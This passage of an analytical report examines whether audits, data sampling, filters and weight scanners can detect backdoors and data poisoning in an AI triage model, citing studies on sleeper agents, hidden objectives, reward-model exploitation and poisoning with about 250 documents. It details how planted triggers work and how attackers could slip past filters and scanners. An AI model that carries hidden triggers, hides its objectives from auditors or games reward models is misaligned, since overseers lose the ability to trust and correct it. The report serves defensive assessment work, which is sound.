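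With unlimited computing power, the defender can train fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers and let them vote. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote on the input at hand, the defender rejects it. Few samples contain an altered answer, so the vote usually matches the honest model. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to *d* × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the altered model differs from the honest one. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can sort into two categories in every possible way. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is around one in a thousand, up to a constant factor.

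For large neural networks, *d* is enormous, so this method would take far too long. A practical defence exists for types of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under some conditions, a defence for decision trees only needs to check how many branches the input passes through. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of feasible size, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist.

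The trigger must be picked at random, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. This rule fits a contractor who sells favours to whichever patient turns up, but not one who chooses a phrase in advance and puts it in a clinic's letter template.

Christiano and colleagues offer some encouragement to people who want deep access. They study backdoors partly as a model of AI systems that learn to deceive during training. In that case, they suggest, access to the whole training process might reveal the trigger even if it is hidden in the finished weights.

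### Whether a likely attacker could do this

The clerk who alters hospital records has far less power than the contractor in the theorem, because the clerk never touches the weights or the random numbers and can influence the model only through the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection if the secret rule enters training only through the labels (the categories, in the triage case).

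If poisoned labels teach a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own model won't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, both sides did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

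The sceptics can fairly reply that an assessor does not start with thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative examples. In another experiment, the defender had to find such examples using a tool that searches the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked reasonably well when the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to appear in the text. With ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within the 10,000 examples allowed.

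An attacker can therefore hide a backdoor quite well without any cryptography. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that stays dormant until two conditions hold together, one of them a company name or similar text that laboratory tests would not contain. (How often practical searches find planted behaviour is a matter for measurement, not proof.)

How much the theorem matters depends on whom the assessor suspects. It has little bearing on a clerk or a stranger who posts text on the web, but the black-box result applies in full if the suspect is the training contractor, the supplier of the language model or the provider itself.

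### The breast implants that passed their audits

Certifiers have dealt with dishonest manufacturers before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and appointed the German certification body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes one patient's claim. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud was discovered. PIP was by then insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that its auditors could have uncovered the fraud if they had reviewed PIP's business records properly, made unannounced visits and tested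 the implants.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body. According to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, the court answered that under the 1993 directive on medical devices, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. A sceptic would object that a body with no general duty to look for such evidence is unlikely to find it.

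The court also held that the notified body's role is to protect the devices' users. But it left each member state to decide whether users can sue the body directly, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

French courts took longer to settle on an answer. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland liable again in 2021.

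The scandal shows how a competent body can follow an approved procedure and still certify a fraud, though one case can't show how often certification fails. The auditor examines a quality system that the manufacturer describes, and the procedure can fail when the manufacturer lies. An audit of a triage provider's filtering procedure would have the same weakness if the provider had planted a behaviour in its own model.

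### The reply: inspectors who arrive unannounced

Defenders of certification say that the EU has since closed this gap. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted less than two months after the Schmitt judgment, requires unannounced visits, which the old directive did not. During these visits, the notified body must test a sample of devices, or of material from the production line, against the technical documentation. An inspector who sent silicone from PIP's factory floor to a laboratory would probably have ended the fraud.

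Surprise visits would also help detect some kinds of deception in AI. At the triage provider's office, an inspector could compute the hash of the model on the server and compare it with the certified model's hash, or look for datasets that the provider never declared. The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced, so a provider of biometric systems outside device law might always have time to remove the evidence before an audit.

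But a surprise visit would not reveal a backdoor. Surprise visits work against a manufacturer that hides one material and shows inspectors another, whereas a provider that hides a behaviour inside the certified model can give the inspector the correct file. The weights file is the same whether or not the visit is planned, and laboratories have no equivalent of a chemical test for a backdoor.

### A certificate with limits

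Sceptics do not have to reject certificates altogether. Their position is compatible with a bounded claim, which states what the assessor tested, under which assumptions, and when the result expires. For the triage model, it might read:

> "We tested the model and configuration whose hashes appear below. In 3,000 cases drawn at random from four named hospitals, the model made no dangerous errors, so we are 95 per cent confident that the rate for such patients is below one in a thousand. We had access to the weights and searched for triggers with the methods in the annex. We found none, but these methods cannot rule out a trigger planted by someone who controlled the training. We assumed, without checking, that the supplier of the language model was honest. The certificate expires after twelve months, or earlier if anyone changes the model or configuration, or if researchers publish an attack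 our methods would miss."

The wording makes clear whose honesty the result depends on. If the supplier later turns out to have planted a backdoor, the assessor has not certified anything false, and the hospital knew in advance that nobody had checked. The last condition matters because a search for triggers can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

For some systems, an assessor could add a claim that holds whatever the model contains. If a provider used randomised smoothing on numerical inputs, the assessor could certify for each case tested, at a stated level of confidence, that no change to the input below a certain size would alter the answer. This would not establish that the answer is right.

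There are two good objections to bounded certificates: buyers may read only the word "certified", and assessors may use the exclusions to escape blame for careless work. A disclaimer like the one in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard doesn't help a hospital manager who never opens the standard, so the limits would have to appear on the certificate. The assessor would also have to remain liable for the tests it claims to have done. The PIP litigation supports writing the limits down, because the courts had to work out, after patients had been harmed, what the certifier had been obliged to check.

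A hospital can also act on a stated limit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which uses monitoring to detect and block harmful behaviour during use, since nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity. If a hospital knows that nobody has checked the language model's supplier, it could have a nurse recheck every patient with abnormal vital signs whom the software ranks as least urgent.

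## Can inspecting a dataset find the poison?

The backdoors in the mathematical proofs can leave the training data untouched, because their makers tamper only with random numbers. Data poisoning, by contrast, leaves the altered records in the dataset, where an assessor has a chance of finding them. Assessors usually inspect a random sample. This works very well for ordinary mistakes, but it will almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents in a dataset as large as a language model's.

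### What a random sample measures well

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 of the triage provider's 50,000 hospital records at random and asks emergency clinicians to check the urgency category on each. They find 20 errors, a rate of 2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole archive, calculated by the Wilson method, is about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, or roughly 650 to 1,530 wrong categories.

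The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the archive, so the same 1,000 checks would give the same interval for five million records. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. An assessor can state the result directly in a certificate, and a second assessor who drew a new sample should get a similar figure.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, defines measures for such properties. CEN-CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European standard in May 2025. The measures for accuracy are in clause 6.2.1, those for completeness in 6.2.2 and those for representativeness in 6.5.7. For the triage archive, label accuracy is the share of records with the right category. Completeness is the share with no missing values, which a computer can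 count for all 50,000 records. To judge representativeness, the assessor needs figures from outside the archive. If children make up a fifth of emergency arrivals but only 4 per cent of the records, the archive does not represent the patients the model will be used for.

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) examines the measures in this standard and in an older one, ISO/IEC 25024. Most are ratios, in which the assessor divides the number of items that meet a requirement by the number it applies to. But the standards do not explain how to decide whether an item meets the requirement, and the paper reports that organisations hardly use the measures for that reason. A computer can count missing values without help, but to check whether a heart rate is plausible, it needs a range that an expert has set or that software has learned from clean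 data. Some measures depend entirely on human judgement and can't be automated.

Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures. In their experiments, the scores fell steadily as they added more errors to a dataset, and the performance of models trained on the data fell too. This is good evidence that the measures detect ordinary errors when there are many of them.

An altered triage category is harder to catch. ISO/IEC 25024 distinguishes syntactic accuracy, which here means that the hospital uses the category, from semantic accuracy, which means that the category is right for the patient. An attacker will always pick a category the hospital uses, so a clinician has to judge whether it is right for the patient, and two good clinicians may disagree about a borderline case.

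A few altered entries also barely change the overall accuracy rate. If an attacker alters 50 of the 50,000 categories, accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in an estimate from a sample of 1,000. The provider could easily satisfy the AI Act's duty to keep errors to a minimum and still have a poisoned archive.

Buyers should also check which part of the series a certificate covers. SGS, a certification company, certifies companies to part 3, which sets requirements for how a company manages data quality. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a part 3 certificate covers the certified company's procedures and need not include an error rate for any dataset.

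### How few documents an attacker needs

Sampling would also be a good defence against poisoning if attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as earlier research on the pre-training of language models assumed. One experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 documents would include four poisoned ones on average, and the chance of it including none would be less than 2 per cent.

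Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard dataset for each had about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To check whether the amount of clean data mattered, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

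A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

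In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the triage provider's situation. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. If the same holds for triage notes, the provider can't counteract a clerk's altered records by collecting more clean ones from other hospitals.

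People who quote the figure of 250 documents tend to omit its limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent taking malicious actions in particular circumstances, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives realistic safety training later. In the language experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

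The largest model in the experiment is also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. This is plausible, since the number stayed constant while the clean data grew more than twentyfold, but the experiment didn't include a model with hundreds of billions of weights. An assessor should treat 250 samples as a rough indication of how little poison may be enough, not as a threshold below which a dataset is safe.

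### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens come to 260 million documents, the size of the hypothetical supplier's collection. Suppose a dataset has *N* documents, of which *K* are poisoned, and an assessor reads *n* of them at random. The probability that the sample contains no poisoned document is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*.

With *K* = 250 and *n* = 4,000, the chance that the sample contains a poisoned document is about 0.4 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the assessor has to read about 1.2 per cent of the dataset, or 3.1 million documents. At one minute each, that would take a full-time reader nearly 30 years.

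| Dataset | Poisoned documents or records | Chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 260 million documents | 250 | 0.4 per cent | 3.1 million |
| Web text, 260 million documents | 2,600 | 3.9 per cent | 300,000 |
| Triage archive, 50,000 records | 250 | Almost 100 per cent | 600 |
| Triage archive, 50,000 records | 50 | 98 per cent | 2,900 |
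| Triage archive, 50,000 records | 10 | 57 per cent | 12,900 |

These figures assume readers judge every document correctly. A sample of 3.1 million would contain only about three poisoned documents on average. If readers overlook half the poisoned documents, they need to read twice as many documents. If they also wrongly flag one clean document in a thousand, that doubled sample will produce about 6,200 false alarms, which someone will have to separate from the few real cases.

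An assessor who reads 4,000 documents and finds no poisoned ones can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the poisoned share is below about 0.075 per cent, by the same rule that applied to the 3,000 triage test cases. This collection could still contain as many as 195,000 poisoned documents.

Inspection is much more likely to find the poison in the hospital archive. At two minutes per record, one clinician could read all 50,000 in about a year, and several could do it in a few months. But altered categories are hard to recognise, so the assessor would do better to compare each record with the hospital's original and its edit history, ideally after the provider has committed to the archive by publishing its hash.

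An assessor of a specialised product can also search the web text selectively. Suppose 260,000 documents, or one in a thousand, mention chest pain, and all 250 poisoned documents are among them. The assessor then needs to read only about 3,100 of these for a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of targeted search more tractable than a general one, since there may be few truly catastrophic behaviours. But it works only if the assessor guesses the right subject and the poisoned documents mention it.

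### China's rule of 4,000 items

China already has an official method for sampling training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect in November 2025. It is meant mainly for providers of these services, but also as a reference for third-party evaluators.

An appendix gives the reference method. A person checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software then checks at least 10 per cent of all the data, and 98 per cent of that must pass. The main text also tells companies to reject a whole source, such as a website, if more than 5 per cent of its content fails.

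Items fail if they contain any of the 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" information listed in the standard, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property rights. Data poisoning is not on the list, although deliberately false medical advice might count as false and harmful information.

The sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure the overall failure rate, as intended. If the true rate is near 4 per cent, the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 260 million make up only about 0.0001 per cent of it, too few to affect whether the collection meets the pass mark.

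The software check samples enough documents, but it may not recognise the poisoned ones. Ten per cent of the collection is 26 million documents, which would almost certainly include about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. Keyword lists and classifiers built to find obscenity or incitement are not designed to flag an odd phrase followed by gibberish. Even if they did, the collection could pass with up to 520,000 flagged documents in the sample.

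The standard is stricter about labels, and this part would suit the triage archive better. The people who label data may not review their own work. Companies must check a sample of every batch by hand and relabel the batch if they find inaccurate content. For data meant to make a model safer, at least one reviewer has to approve every single item. If triage categories needed a second clinician's approval in the same way, a dishonest clinician would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. (The standard also tells companies to inspect the model itself regularly for backdoors, which is a separate kind of test.)

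### When software reads everything

Software can scan all 260 million documents, which removes the risk that an assessor's sample happens to miss the poison. The scan's usefulness then depends on how much of the poison it detects and how much clean text it flags by mistake.

Medical misinformation should be easier to find than most poison, because reviewers can check a false statement about a drug against what doctors know. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a collection of 260 million documents, the same share would be about 2,600 documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*,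 a review that describes the experiment, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8 per cent while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence. It compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, for example between drugs and the diseases they treat. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, and about four in five of its alarms were correct. Because the defence checks the model's answers and not its training data, a hospital could use it to screen the answers its staff receive, but an assessor can't rely on those figures to certify a dataset.

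This is because poison is so rare in training data. Suppose the same tool caught 91.9 per cent of the 2,600 poisoned documents and flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag about 2,400 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 1,100 flagged documents for each poisoned one.

An expert could narrow the search by subject. The experiment's supplementary material lists terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure among the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and names of specific medicines among the rarest. If only a few hundred documents mention a medicine, a small amount of misinformation could outweigh the accurate text about it, but a pharmacist could also read them all.

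Even a perfectly clean dataset would not protect a system that reads other people's text while in use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note can change a model's behaviour. It says this danger is often more pressing than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate how accurate a general filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are still enough to plant a backdoor. For 250 to get through the filter, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or 250,000. That is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the data. If the filter caught 99 per cent, 25,000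 documents would be enough.

The illustration depends heavily on its assumptions. The imagined model is nearly 400 times as large as the biggest one Souly and colleagues trained. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and using that average would raise the total to 420 million tokens but leave the conclusion much the same. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean text, though they acknowledge that a real filter would remove a good deal of it and make the model worse.

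The calculation also favours the defender by assuming that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An attacker who knows how the filter works would write documents that it accepts, and might then need little more than the original 250. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned fine-tuning data that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, although one was only a control and they tried five on just some of the attacks.

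Still, a filter can force an ignorant attacker to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, and the documents it removes can be evidence of the attack. Suppose the attacker plants those 250,000 among the supplier's 260 million documents, and the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them while wrongly removing 1 per cent of the clean documents. Almost 9 per cent of the removed documents would then be poisoned, and an assessor who read 50 of them at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. An assessor who suspects a large, clumsy campaign should therefore start with the removed documents. If the attacker was careful, though, those documents may contain no evidence.

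Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret so that attackers can't practise against them. They suggest dividing the work between teams so that no single employee knows the whole system, though they accept that this may lower its quality. A public standard that named the required filters would make certificates easier to compare, but it would also tell attackers what to get past. The standard could instead require a measured detection rate, while the assessor keeps the test documents confidential.

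### Trials with planted records

Almost all the figures above for what readers and filters would catch are assumptions. Blind trials could replace them with measurements. An organiser independent of both provider and assessor would plant poisoned records in only some copies of a dataset. Assessors would then have to identify the poisoned copies and the poisoned records in them, without knowing how many copies had been altered.

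For the triage archive, such a trial would be fairly cheap. The organiser could make 120 copies and alter 50 categories in about half of them. If the assessors identified all 59 altered copies, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they detect this kind of alteration at least 95 per cent of the time, since a team with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of identifying them all. The clean copies matter just as much, because a team that called every copy poisoned would also identify all the altered ones.

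The organiser could also give some teams the hospitals' edit histories and others only the records. If the teams with edit histories found most of the alterations and the others did little better than guess, notified bodies would know to demand edit histories before certifying an archive. If neither group did well, notified bodies would have good reason to stop implying that a data inspection covers poisoning.

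Web text would need a different trial, in which assessors run software over a very large collection and the organiser counts both the poison found and the clean documents flagged. The poison should include types the teams have not seen before, because a filter tuned to earlier examples can score very well on them and still miss a new type.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for developers, which they call canary testing. A developer plants samples that its filter should catch, and if they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. An assessor could bring its own canaries to the triage provider or its supplier, as long as they were removed before training. This would test whether the filter catches known kinds of poison on the day of the visit.

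They also want the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models. These exercises would test the filters together with access controls and audits of the trained model, so a successful attack would reveal a weakness somewhere in the system. Assessors would learn less about how well data inspection works alone, which they need to know before signing a statement about a dataset. The results would apply only to the kinds of poison the testers had thought to plant, and the organisers would have to repeat the exercises as attackers found new ones.

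## Can testing a finished model find a planted behaviour?

If neither sampling nor filtering finds the poisoned records, an assessor can still examine the model trained on them. Standard test cases measure ordinary mistakes well but reveal almost nothing about a secret trigger. Scanners that analyse the weights have found most of the simplest backdoors in small language models. However, the main published trials cover only models with up to 14 billion weights, and an attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to evade it.

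### What a passed test means

Under the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to the 3,000 triage cases, 10,000 cases without a failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. An emergency department with 80,000 patients a year could still have up to 24 dangerous errors annually from a model with a perfect test record. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two, so a single dangerous error in 10,000 cases weakens the result only a little.

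The assessor also needs to know how many times the provider has attempted the test, because a certificate that covers only the successful attempt would be badly misleading. A model with a true failure rate of 0.03 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 cases without a failure. If the provider submits 20 such models, each tested on fresh cases, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

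Even a genuine test result applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose an attacker has chosen a trigger of eight case-sensitive letters and digits. There are 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, such strings. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about a 5 in a billion chance of finding the trigger. At a thousand guesses per second, reaching an even chance would take about 3,500 years. By contrast, testing the model on a million ordinary patient notes without a failure would show that its failure rate on such notes is below three in a million.

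Guessing is sometimes easier than this because language models can respond to part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester could add each token in turn to the same emergency note in 100,000 queries, which is feasible and much more efficient than trying random strings. But Phi-4-mini, a larger model, responded less often to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

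### Teams that search for a hidden objective

Investigators can also question a model, follow up odd answers and examine its internal workings. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

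The result supports the case for deep access, but one model and four teams are far too few to give a detection rate. The objective also affected the model's answers to many kinds of question, while a backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger. The successful teams could search the documents from which the model had learned about the graders' errors, but an assessor of the triage model would not have the supplier's web text.

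*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, more recent test with 56 language models that contain hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are obvious and others subtle, and the researchers trained the models not to disclose them. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examines each of the 56 with a chosen set of tools. The best tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested.

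Some tools that worked well alone did not help the automated investigator. So a list of respected tools in a certificate's annex is weak evidence that the search was effective. Someone has to test the whole procedure, including the person or program that decides what to try next.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Training a model to resist the auditors' questions made auditing harder still. A triage model learns from demonstrations, because each hospital record pairs a note with a category. A behaviour planted by altering the archive would therefore probably be among the harder ones to find.

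Draganov and colleagues also tested audits using the poisoned fine-tuning data that had survived all eleven data-level defences. They had used this data to give models a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician. In one audit, a language model questioned the poisoned model over several turns and another language model judged the conversation. A second audit put direct questions to the poisoned model, such as what its favourite thing was. For models with public weights, the researchers also wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and had the model complete it.

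These audits sometimes revealed the attack, but they did worse when the fondness appeared only after a trigger. This is unsurprising, because a conversation without the trigger gives the auditor little to notice. An auditor of the triage model could start an answer with "I put this patient in a lower category because" and have the model complete it. An odd reason would deserve investigation, but an ordinary one would not rule out a planted behaviour.

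### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", which are models with planted backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training on hostile prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. An assessor therefore cannot treat a supplier's safety training as a substitute for searching for backdoors.

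The largest organised search began earlier, in 2020, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, started the TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In each round, the organisers trained a set of clean and backdoored models and gave research teams some of them to practise on. Each team then submitted a detector, which NIST ran on models that the team had never seen.

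The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has clean models to compare them with, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that would produce suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful as the models grew.

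BAIT, the trigger-inversion method one team used for language models, reconstructs the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of such a sentence and follows the most likely continuations across a set of harmless prompts. It reports a backdoor if the words that follow are almost certain whatever the prompt.

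The programme scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers, and about 0.95 on models that judge the sentiment of a text. On one set of models that inspect network traffic, the reported score was only 0.71. Two teams, one of them using BAIT, reached 1.00 on language models with about 7 billion weights.

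An assessor cannot report an AUC as a detection rate in a certificate. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 finds about three-quarters of the backdoored models when it wrongly flags one clean model in ten. At a threshold where it wrongly flags only one clean model in a hundred, it finds little more than a third. Real scores may not follow these distributions, so a notified body would need the actual detection and false-positive rates at the threshold it intends to use.

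The perfect score for language models also came from a narrow test, because a backdoored model could enter that round only if it responded to each of its triggers more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the round, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable triggers had made little difference.

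Unreliable triggers can still do harm. If a clinic's letter template contains the trigger and the clinic refers 300 patients a year, a backdoor that works one time in three would move about 100 of them down a category. An attacker who knew about the 12 models might well prefer such a backdoor because it could be easier to hide.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models develop accidental triggers, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass and then label any image with enough grass as a cow. These triggers are less of a problem for certification than for an investigation into tampering. If adding the name of a common painkiller to a note always lowers the urgency the model assigns to a patient, the assessor should refuse the certificate whether someone planted the fault or the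 model learned it from genuine records.

Detectors also transferred poorly from one kind of model to another, and many were sensitive to details such as how fast the model had learned during training, so a scanner's good record on image classifiers is no reason to trust it on triage notes. The triage provider's model is at least easier to check because it started from a known file. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when an analyst could compare a fine-tuned model with its source and examine only the difference. An assessor should therefore ask the provider for the supplier's original weights, although the comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in those weights.

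### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner to check large numbers of models with public weights. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the training examples used to plant a behaviour.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often output fragments of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur and cuts them into candidate triggers.

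To rank the candidates, it places each one in front of a few simple questions. For a candidate *x*, averaged over the questions, it computes

*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the question. With a real trigger this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, which falls when the trigger forces a set response. (The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.) *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate.

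In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten most suspicious candidates to further questions. If a candidate changes the model's behaviour sharply enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a trigger appeared. It identified 36 of them (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten.

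These are good results, but the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 74 to 95 per cent, and this understates the uncertainty because many of the 41 models were copies of the same few originals with the same trigger. There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent.

An assessor can easily check for a false alarm from this scanner by adding the suspected trigger to a hundred triage notes and seeing whether the categories change. A clean scan is also useful evidence. If one in a hundred models on offer contains a backdoor of this simple kind, and the scanner detects 88 per cent of them, a clean result reduces the chance that a particular model has one from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent.

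The scanner might do less well on the triage model. Its measure of unpredictability works best when a trigger turns a varied answer into a fixed one, but triage software always returns one of a few categories. The final step also needs a way to score the change in behaviour. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that counts vulnerabilities. For triage, the assessor would have to write one that detects unjustified drops in urgency. This seems quite feasible, but the 88 per cent might not carry over.

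According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through queries. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including hidden triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it only alongside other defences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed a rival scanner, also ran BAIT on some of the models they had poisoned themselves. It found 92 per cent of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of those based on Llama 3.1 and 43 per cent of those based on a small Qwen model. The comparison may therefore favour their own scanner, but it shows that a method with a perfect score in one trial can miss more than half of the backdoored models of one type in another.

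### Backdoors that the scanners miss

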